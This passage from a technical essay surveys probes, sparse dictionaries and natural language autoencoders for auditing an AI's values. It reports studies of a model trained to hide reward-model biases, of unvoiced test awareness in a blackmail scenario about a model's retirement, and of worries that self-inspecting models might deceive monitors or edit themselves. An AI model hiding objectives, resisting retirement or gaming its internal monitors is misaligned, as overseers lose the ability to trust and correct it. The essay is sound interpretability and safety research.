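A probe needs a hundred times as many examples to find a feature a tenth as strong. Even with 820,000 examples, the probe could barely detect the weaker feature in any single activation, so the auditor could draw conclusions only about averages over many inputs.

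These formulas don't depend on how often the feature occurs in ordinary text, but the auditor still has to guess which inputs evoke it. If only a fraction f of the positive inputs do, the average difference falls from m to fm and the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/f². For a feature of strength 3σ, estimating the direction takes 910 examples if every positive input activates it, but 91,000 if only a tenth do. A rare value is therefore almost as hard to find as a faint one when the auditor guesses its triggers badly.

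Small imbalances in the inputs can also hide a faint feature. Suppose politeness has strength 3σ, and 52 per cent of the positive inputs are polite but only 48 per cent of the negative ones. The averages then differ by 0.04 × 3σ = 0.12σ along the politeness direction, which is more than the 0.1σ from the faint feature. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the probe without shrinking this difference, so the probe would still partly detect politeness.

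Closely matched pairs help with both problems. They keep politeness equal, and subtracting one version from the other cancels whatever the two share. If the shared content accounts for 90 per cent of the noise variance, the auditor needs only a tenth as many examples. The assumption that noise is equal in all directions is also sometimes too pessimistic. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If a faint feature lies along a direction with little noise, a probe that gives less weight to the noisier directions could find it with far fewer examples.

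When positive examples are scarce, an auditor can add negative ones. With unequal classes, the squared length of ε becomes dσ²/n₊ + dσ²/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Unlimited negatives remove the second term, which halves the number of positives needed. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this with 1 to 10 positive examples. Compared with equal classes, training with 1,750 negatives for spam raised the AUC of the best probes by an average of 0.045, and training with 340 negatives for honesty raised it by an average of 0.055. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared.

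They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar. Tyagi and Heimersheim worry that a misaligned model might likewise struggle to write varied examples of its own misalignment. An AI could have the same difficulty writing test cases for a value it has hardly ever acted on.

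These probes worked with so few examples because spam and dishonesty leave strong traces. By the formula above, ten positives are enough only if the difference is at least about 20σ, 200 times the size of the faint feature in the table.

### Dictionaries trained on chosen text

An auditor may know roughly what kind of text a value would appear in without being able to name the value. Training a dictionary on that kind of text is a compromise between a probe and an open search. If the value is active on one token in ten million of web text but one in a thousand of the chosen text, a latent for it is useful ten thousand times as often. But choosing the text doesn't make the feature stronger, so a feature too weak to pass the sparsity penalty's threshold still gets no latent.

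Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search a web corpus for similar passages. They then continued training an existing dictionary for the model Gemma-2b on the 13.9 million tokens they collected. They counted a word in a set of physics texts as covered if it was among the ten words that some latent promotes most strongly. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare words than one they had trained further on the general corpus.

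Their second experiment used a classifier that tells professors from nurses. It had learned only from biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers started with five biographies, retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text, and specialised a set of dictionaries on it. When they removed gender-related latents, accuracy on the worst-served group, for example male nurses, rose to 88.5 per cent with the specialised dictionaries, compared with 76.0 per cent with general ones. The specialised dictionaries also had more active latents, 908 against 602. But the researchers selected the latents using correctly labelled, balanced data, which an auditor looking for an unknown value would not have. The accuracy advantage also shrank to half a percentage point once they retrained the classifier.

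Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective to put more emphasis on inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly. If L_i is the loss on input i, the tilted loss over N inputs is

(1/t) log( (1/N) Σ_i e^(tL_i) )

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and when t is very large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose a dictionary misses a feature of strength 3 on one token in a thousand and reconstructs everything else perfectly. The loss on that token is 9, so the average loss is 0.009, but at t = 1 the tilted loss is 2.2, which pushes the dictionary strongly towards learning the feature during training. Tilting doesn't help in this way with faint features. If the dictionary misses a feature of strength 0.1 on every token, the tilted loss is 0.01, the same as the average. In practice, tilting also emphasises tokens that are hard to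 reconstruct for unrelated reasons.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical text alone. These explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than general Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis, one for sensations of taste and one for an enzyme test that distinguishes bacteria. The latents that the paper lists for a general dictionary include ones for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". A linear rule also predicted less of what the specialised dictionaries left unexplained, which would be expected if they had learned features that the general ones lacked.

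The two lists are selections, so they don't show how many medical features each dictionary contained. About 94 per cent of the training examples came from a single collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format of those questions. Similarly, when Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their physics papers, reconstruction improved on similar papers but got worse on physics text in another format.

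O'Neill and colleagues' most relevant example for values comes from Kissane and colleagues, who found that dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text had no features for a chat model's refusals, while dictionaries trained on chats did. A disposition that developers train into an assistant may hardly appear in web text, so an auditor should at least include conversations and decisions in which the model has to make a choice in the dictionary's training data. A dictionary trained on decisions about people in need could also reveal features that the auditor did not expect, such as pity or contempt.

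### Plain probes against probes on latents

An auditor who has both labelled examples and a dictionary could train the probe on the dictionary's latents instead of the raw activations. This seems promising because each latent should represent one concept, and a probe that uses only a few latents is less likely to pick up accidental differences. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea by adding such probes to a set of ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on new examples.

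Adding the latents did not help on average with plenty of data, with very little data or with unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, probes on latents also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong and when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. Probes on the last token's latents beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6 per cent, but the figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt.

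A latent for "living room" detected the phrase in English prompts with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. A latent that appears to represent concern for people could be just as narrow.

A plain linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999 on jailbreaks and datasets that were not in its training data, although Smith and colleagues had expected dictionaries to do best on unfamiliar inputs. No single dictionary latent could fit even the training examples. Around 20 latents together fit them and worked on similar test inputs, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chats closed about half of the gap.

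Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. The AUC of these probes was 0.002 lower on familiar inputs and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than that of probes trained on the original activations. The reconstruction therefore left out some of the information about harmful intent, which mattered little on familiar inputs but more on unfamiliar ones. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, their team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. They could not tell whether the dictionary had learned the concept badly or the model has no single concept of harmful intent to learn.

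A similar gap appears outside language models. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that property.

A follow-up, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), points to a weakness in plain probes that the earlier comparisons could have missed. It simulated concepts that appear together in training but in new combinations in the test. For example, if kindness always comes with someone in distress in the auditor's examples, a probe can score well by detecting distress, and will then miss kindness toward people who are content but powerless. With up to 500 simulated concepts, a linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.83 on new combinations. A slower method, which learns a dictionary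 and then solves for the best sparse code separately for every activation, reached 0.92, or about 0.97 when given the true directions. With thousands of concepts, however, the directions it learned were badly wrong and it did worse than the plain probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any number of concepts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues connect this weakness to superposition. If a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs roughly 20,000. Activations often have about 4,096 dimensions. These figures ignore constant factors, so only the contrast between them is informative. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the slower method averaged 95.8 per cent, the plain probe 95.6 and a sparse autoencoder 94.6. None of those tasks involved new combinations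 of concepts, and the researchers know of no public benchmark for language models that tests them. For now, an auditor with labelled examples should start with a plain probe and vary the other concepts that appear alongside the value.

Dictionaries have been more useful for finding things that nobody was looking for. A latent led Smith and colleagues to the question marks in their data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a well-known dataset. Many of those labels were wrong, and the latent classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than a probe trained on the dataset. The researchers later found that logistic regression could expose the same errors, but they first noticed them because of the latent. Like those labels, an auditor's ideas about which situations call for kindness could be wrong.

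Because probes take little compute to train, an AI could list a thousand possible values and train a probe for each. If it accepted any difference of two standard errors, about 23 of a thousand absent values would pass by chance. Requiring 3.9 standard errors would reduce the expected number to 0.05, and by the formula above each probe would need only about twice as many examples. The harder problem is that the list would contain only values the AI had thought of. It would probably omit, for example, a slight wish that people should finish whatever they start.

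## Reading activations in words, and using the model as its own auditor

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method Anthropic published in May 2026, turns an activation into a short passage of English. An unexpected value could appear in that passage, whereas a probe can find only values that someone has named, and a sparse dictionary can show only those for which it has learned a latent. The model that writes the passage starts as a copy of the model under study, so the method comes close to an AI reading its own activations.

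### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA as a pair of language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser starts as a full copy of the target model. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, and at one position the activation h replaces the vector that would normally represent a word. The verbaliser writes four or five snippets of text, totalling less than 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops after the layer h came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its activation on the last token into an estimate ĥ of h.

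Training reduces the average error

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

over activations from a large body of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable because both models first train on readable summaries. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at a random point and asked it to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. During the later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction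 improved.

The summaries alone typically bring the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

The verbaliser has no fixed list of latents, so rare features don't compete for places on it. A faint feature is still at a disadvantage. In the background section's French example, the faint concern made up about a thousandth of the activation's squared length. Mentioning it could reduce the error by roughly that much, while these NLAs leave 200 to 400 times as much unexplained. Because the description has a limited length, the verbaliser will usually reduce the error more by adding a detail about the French.

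### False details and useful themes

The descriptions often contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check the descriptions against that text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description mentioned a chronicle that was not in the passage. Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than names or quotations. True claims were also more likely to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

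The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and test them by other means. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before any plausible cue in the prompt, such as the word "vodka". The researchers suspected from this that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples.

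An auditor can also edit a description and use it to steer the model. In one test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one token in the system prompt, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation made the model give odd numbers much more often than adding a random vector did. The test is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. But an auditor could use the same technique on the night-time delivery from the previous section, changing "wants to let the patients sleep"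 to "doesn't mind waking the patients", and see whether the model takes a different route.

### Suspicions the model does not voice

A slight value might affect a model's choice without appearing in its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for similar cases, in which a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test. The NLA's descriptions of the same transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

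To measure this more widely, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. It counted as aware in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 it never voiced a suspicion. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic, it counted as aware in only two, both conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives the rate as 26 per cent for SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent for real conversations with Claude. Measured awareness rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

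In the blackmail test, the model often voiced its suspicion, but the NLA detected awareness in fewer transcripts than reading the responses did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned a test. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to that passage showed no sign of suspicion.

If a thought is visible in a share s of tokens, the chance of catching it at least once in 50 random tokens is

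1 − (1 − s)^50

which is 39 per cent for a thought visible in one token in a hundred and 5 per cent for one in a thousand. Reading every token is expensive, because each description takes about 500 tokens. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need five million, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. To come across a value that is active on one token in ten million of ordinary text, an auditor would have to generate about five billion tokens of description. A self-audit would therefore need to start from decisions likely to evoke the value, or use a cheap probe to choose which tokens to read.

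### Looking for a hidden objective

The best-known test of auditing tools uses a model organism that Marks and colleagues built from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and avoiding advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

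Bricken and colleagues later gave the investigation to an auditing agent, a language model that questions the target and uses tools on it without human help. The agent could succeed with a sparse dictionary trained on the same text as the target, including the invented documents, but it failed with a dictionary trained on text that lacked them. The successful dictionary may have been mainly an elaborate way to search the training data.

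Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an NLA and a dictionary, both trained only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original experiment, and gave it different combinations of tools in different runs. They counted a run as successful if the auditor's report established that the target knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models.

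Agents with the NLA could succeed without any access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions along the response, and found the habit described as one of the "known reward model biases". The dictionary did not reliably help. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. Dubach puts the NLA's success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, four to five times that of the baselines, so most runs failed. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found. When agents could search only the first-stage training text, they quickly found the invented documents, and the NLA did not help.

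The NLA's training text never mentioned the Oxford study, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the target, which had already learned about the study. A dictionary, by contrast, has to learn every concept from its own training text. This gives the NLA an advantage in a search for rare values, because its verbaliser starts with even the target's rarest concepts.

However, a slight kindness would be harder to find than this objective, because the target had learned from documents that described its preferences and gave them a common explanation. An AI's natural values come with no such documents. A description that mentions the study also doesn't show what the model does, because the study listed 52 preferences and the model was trained to act on 47. The description fits the other five equally well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that the results of such audits can depend heavily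 on how researchers implanted the trait, and that it is unclear whether those results carry over to traits that arise naturally.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the right layer might need to train several NLAs. The main stage of training one for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

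An AI that is about to revise itself could also look at what the revision changes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, and gave the difference to an NLA. The descriptions recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned models. Subtraction could help with faint values, as with matched pairs of inputs for a probe. In the French example, if a revision removed only the concern, the difference would contain nothing else. A real revision would also change many other things, probably by larger amounts.

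### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction is not evidence that a description is right about what an activation does. They imagine a description which says that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class could leave the reconstruction just as good. The reward measures whether the text picks out the right activation, and text that misstates the activation's purpose can do that equally well.

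*How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to demonstrating this. The researchers replaced the initial summaries for a Qwen2.5-7B NLA with entirely implausible statements. After training, the NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points to a similar gap in Chalnev's closely related, independently developed method. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

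An NLA might describe the delivery decision as "route passes a hospital ward at night; wants to let the patients sleep". The ward and the hour identify the activation. The wish would suggest kindness, but it might come from the verbaliser's habits rather than the activation, because the verbaliser learned to write from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

Šekrst and Geld raise the same objection to the tests of evaluation awareness. A state that merely tracks how artificial a prompt looks would have passed all of them without being a belief about a test. They also object that the advice to confirm NLA findings by other means can't be followed where it matters most, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden objectives. They worry that readers will take the descriptions as testimony, particularly because Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language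 Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

They propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and treating any claim about what a state does as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. The editing technique makes such claims fairly easy to test. If editing a clause leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that clause. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

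I think the argument is right about the score, but it does little to weaken the case for using NLAs to generate hypotheses. In the hidden-objective audit, the descriptions led agents to a true explanation that they rarely found without them. A weak value would be harder to confirm, though. If removing the wish to let the patients sleep doesn't change the route, the wish may be invented, or real but too weak to affect that choice.

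### Whether the tools reveal more than asking does

An auditor could avoid much of this trouble by asking the model about its choices, so the tools need to reveal something that questioning does not. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether several of them do. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed attributes. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule correctly, another third learned to give a confident explanation that named the wrong attributes, and the rest had no training in explanation.

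For each model, the auditor (a fixed pair of GPT models) saw ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool's output can raise the best achievable accuracy by no more than

√(I/2)

where I is the information, in nats, that the output adds about a new decision beyond the examples and any explanation. To gain 5 percentage points, a tool must therefore supply at least 0.005 nats that the auditor could not already get by questioning. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions in per cent.

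| Seen besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse dictionary | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves correctly. When they didn't, only relevance patching and a simpler method of the same kind reliably helped. Both use gradients to estimate how much each attribute affected the answer. The dictionary and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, made no reliable difference.

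Zhong and colleagues found out why by checking what each tool's output depended on. Most of the other tools mainly responded to which attribute was in the text, whether or not the rule used it, so they mainly detected concepts rather than values. Scores based on the dictionary distinguished attributes in the rule from the rest no better than chance (AUC about 0.50), while the gradient methods exceeded 0.79. Gradients estimate ∂y/∂z, the derivative introduced in the background section, which is close to zero for a lightly weighted value. Although Pando's attributes were decisive for many inputs, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent with every tool once a rule used four of them.

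Zhong and colleagues published *Pando* a month before NLAs appeared, so it doesn't include them. The nearest evidence concerns activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. In tests that Barez and colleagues summarise, these oracles gave auditing agents no clear gains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could shift an oracle's scores by 10 per cent in either direction, and that oracles confidently made things up. If an auditor asks whether an activation shows concern for the patients, the oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question itself. An NLA isn't given a question, so its mention of the patients is better evidence.

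Asking a model direct questions can mislead in the same way. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B with 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training. The model falsely confessed on four of them, claiming among other things to have a goal it was not meant to disclose to users.

### When the auditor is the model it audits

No published work appears to show a model using interpretability tools to audit its own values unprompted. In the hidden-objective test, researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent, driven by GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet, that studies models from the Gemma 2 family. Given a request such as "find features related to Spanish", the agent looks for latents that separate Spanish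 prompts from others. To explain a latent, it writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 that should not, runs them, and revises its explanation where the results disagree. The revised explanation beat the first for 64 to 83 per cent of latents, depending on the model driving the agent. One latent first labelled as troubleshooting turned out to respond to informal French.

A model could run the same procedure on a copy of itself. One reason to expect good results is privileged access, the idea that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning several models to explain the same target model. One task was to predict how the target's answer would change when the researchers replaced part of its activations. When the target was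 Qwen3-8B, a trained copy of it got 64 per cent of these predictions exactly right, compared with 54 per cent for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. Another task was to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question, and here the copy scored 83 per cent and Llama 58 per cent. Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 5 per cent on the first task and 9 per cent on the second when explaining itself.

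The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, and the explainer doesn't have to be the same model. In a third task, explainers described what activated a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. On whole activations, a copy of the target scored 50 out of 100 and the older Llama-3-8B scored 49, while Qwen scored 21. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached only 34, even after the researchers trained a map to align its activations with the target's. Training a model to explain itself also needed little data. With under 1 per cent of the training features, the copy reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final performance, depending on the measure.

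Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, expects this advantage to extend to many other kinds of explanation, because a model has direct access to all its own computations while an outside explainer has only what someone gives it. The explainers may still miss weak values, because their training labels come from existing tools, including sparse dictionaries. If a dictionary has no latent for a slight kindness, no training example shows the explainer what one looks like. The explainers did generalise from dictionary latents to whole activations, so they are not limited to what the dictionary contains, but nobody has tested whether they can describe something it missed.

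A self-audit is also easy to repeat, since an AI can rerun the same decision thousands of times with small changes. If each run of the hidden-objective audit succeeds 13 per cent of the time, ten independent runs have a 75 per cent chance of at least one success. The auditor would then have to work out which of the ten conflicting reports was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could do this only because they already knew the answer.

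Repeated runs of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reading of a value has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two readings have a correlation of ρ. The average of n readings then has an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

which never falls below ρσ², however large n is. With ρ at 0.2, a million readings by copies of one model are no better than five independent ones.

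One reason a verbaliser and reconstructor copied from the same model can share errors is that they have the same concepts. Both could use "concern for the patients" for what is really a habit of polite wording. The reconstructor would still recover the activation from that description, so accurate reconstruction wouldn't reveal the mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

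The AI would also have to interpret the results, and Soares pointed out that kindness has many versions. An AI that took kindness to mean granting wishes literally would search for that, perhaps find it, and conclude that it was kind. An outside auditor might notice the mistake, but a second run of the same AI probably would not. It therefore makes sense to add an auditor with different training. Li and colleagues' results suggest it would read the activations less accurately, but its mistakes would be less correlated with the AI's own.

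### Hyper-introspection and its risks

In 2025, a critic of Anthropic's interpretability plans introduced the term "hyper-introspection" for a more ambitious kind of self-audit. A hyper-introspective model could inspect its own weights, activations and gradients, trace a mistake or bias to its origin, and recommend or even make changes to itself. The critic compares this to working out why he disliked mushrooms. At the age of three he ate one in the garden and had his stomach pumped, and for years he was sure that he hated them. When he realised where the dislike probably came from, he tried them again, and now he likes them.

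The critic mainly warns that if developers reward a model for what its internal monitoring shows, training will favour models whose internals look good to the monitor, including deceptive ones. He also thinks that a model with a working picture of its own tendencies might revise that picture partly to serve its goals, and that people would struggle to oversee changes they don't understand. Li and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that models that understand themselves better might become better at deception, and that users might trust fluent self-descriptions too much.

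One objection is that opaque systems are hard to oversee too, and another is that inspecting a network doesn't give a system the ability or the wish to edit it. The critic's reply to the first is that nobody should build systems smarter than humans. He accepts that inspecting and editing are separate capabilities, but points out that the same companies are developing both. He calls his argument speculative and doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is. An audit that only reads a frozen copy, and whose results are never used in training, would avoid much of the danger he describes.

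But an AI that wants to preserve its values through a revision would have to act on what it finds, and this could harm a weak value in two ways. First, if an AI's description of itself left out a slight kindness, training its behaviour to match its explanations, as Li proposes, could remove the kindness. Second, an AI that did find a slight kindness might trace it to an accident in its training data and, like someone who learns why they dislike mushrooms, see no reason to keep it.

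## Would weak kindness lie in the part the tools miss?

A model can represent what other people want in great detail without giving those wants any weight. Templeton and colleagues made a similar point about the latents for lying and deception they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, noting that a model may represent lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying. An auditor looking for kindness could miss the concept itself, or find it but miss its small influence on the model's choices.

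### The case for the missed part

The kindness Christiano and Soares disagree about may be conditional, since no model has yet had to decide what to do with humans it no longer needs. A disposition that responds only to the real situation would leave no activations for a dictionary or a probe to learn from, even though a model's training text contains plenty of stories about powerful beings and helpless ones. Describing the situation in a prompt may not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 often took staged scenarios for tests, and a model may treat imagined humans differently from real ones.

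Ordinary training also does little to strengthen kindness. Suppose one assistant helps users only out of trained habit, and another also cares about them slightly. If both give the same answers in every training example, they have the same loss, so training neither strengthens the extra concern nor removes it. The concern could survive as a by-product of learning from human text but add too little to the activations for a dictionary to give it its own latent.

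The tools may also miss kindness because it is complicated. Lampinen (2025), in *Representation biases*, explains that networks may represent simple, linear features more strongly and more consistently than complex, nonlinear ones. Whether a text is cheerful is a fairly simple feature, while what a particular weak agent would want and whether a given act would really help are much more complex. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that low-variance features, which autoencoders tend to neglect, may still be important to the computation.

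Lampinen's extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The results are correct, but the intermediate steps look like noise to anyone who inspects them. A language model's values are unlikely to be hidden this thoroughly, but the example shows that a system can use information without representing it in a readable form.

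### The case for the part the tools explain

Much of what people write, including novels, obituaries, advice columns and complaints to landlords, describes what someone wants and whether the people who could provide it do so. A model must represent wants and concern to predict such text well, and it needs those representations often, so they should be among the common, strong features that dictionaries learn early.

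Research on emotions supports this. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along emotion directions had measurable effects in all nine models tested, including the smallest, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion directions stay consistent across layers, datasets and languages.

On this view, the concept may have only a weak effect on the model's own choices. Imagine two networks with identical weights up to layer 20. In one, concern for the patients on a hospital ward slightly affects the route of a night-time delivery through the later layers, while in the other it has no effect. Both networks have the same layer-20 activations on the same prompt, so neither a probe nor a dictionary at that layer could tell them apart, even if the dictionary left no residue. The networks differ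 in how the later layers use the concern, which the derivative ∂y/∂z from the background section measures.

The second case is stronger for the concept of kindness, but it applies less well to a disposition that needs circumstances the model has never met. Even if the concept is common, the model may not connect it to its own decisions when those circumstances arise.

### Why a trillionth of resources need not mean a trillionth of magnitude

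A household may spend a few pounds a year on salt, but it would pay far more if it had to. The bill depends mainly on the price of salt, so it is a poor measure of how much the household wants salt.

The same is true of an AI that wants existing humans to live well. Suppose this costs a share c of its resources, and let v be the value the AI places on it, on a scale where spending everything on its other projects is worth 1. If the value of those projects rises in proportion to what the AI spends on them, it helps the humans whenever

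v > c

If c is a trillionth, an AI with v = 2 × 10⁻¹² provides for the humans, and so does one with v = 0.1. Both use a trillionth of their resources, although the second cares 50 billion times as much. The share of resources an AI uses for the humans is therefore only a lower limit on how much it cares.

The share does measure the strength of a preference that never runs out. Suppose an AI gives away a share g of its resources and has the utility

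(1 − s) ln(1 − g) + s ln g

The best choice is g = s, so an AI that gives away a trillionth has a weight of a trillionth. The logarithmic form is plausible because Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that logarithmic curves often fit how language models value different quantities of a good.

Even then, a tiny weight doesn't imply a tiny activation. A feature's contribution to a decision score is its activation multiplied by the weight later layers give it, so a concern could have an activation of 3, like the French feature in the earlier example, and a weight of a trillionth.

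Rounding makes such a literal trillionth unlikely, though. Language models commonly compute in bfloat16, a number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. In this format, and even in one that keeps seven digits, 1 plus a trillionth rounds to 1. A contribution a trillionth as large as the others would therefore usually be lost when the network added them up. An AI that does spend a trillionth of its resources on humans is more likely to have a preference of ordinary strength that takes few resources to satisfy, or to have worked out the share in its reasoning, as someone writing a will might decide to leave ten pounds to a cat shelter. In both cases, the relevant activations would be of ordinary size when the AI made the decision.

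The sacrifice may also be well above a trillionth. A rough guess from the same debate is that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month. A very impatient AI would count that as a large loss, and its kindness would have to be correspondingly strong for it to accept the delay.

### Reading a preference from activations

Whether an auditor could find the pull as well as the concept depends on whether networks represent how much they favour something. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had the models choose between pairs of them many times, with the options in both orders. Choices were not perfectly consistent, so the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², and fitted these to the choices with the formula

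P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A preference is weak on this scale if the difference in average utility is small compared with the noise underneath it. At 51 per cent, for instance, the difference is only 0.025 of the noise.

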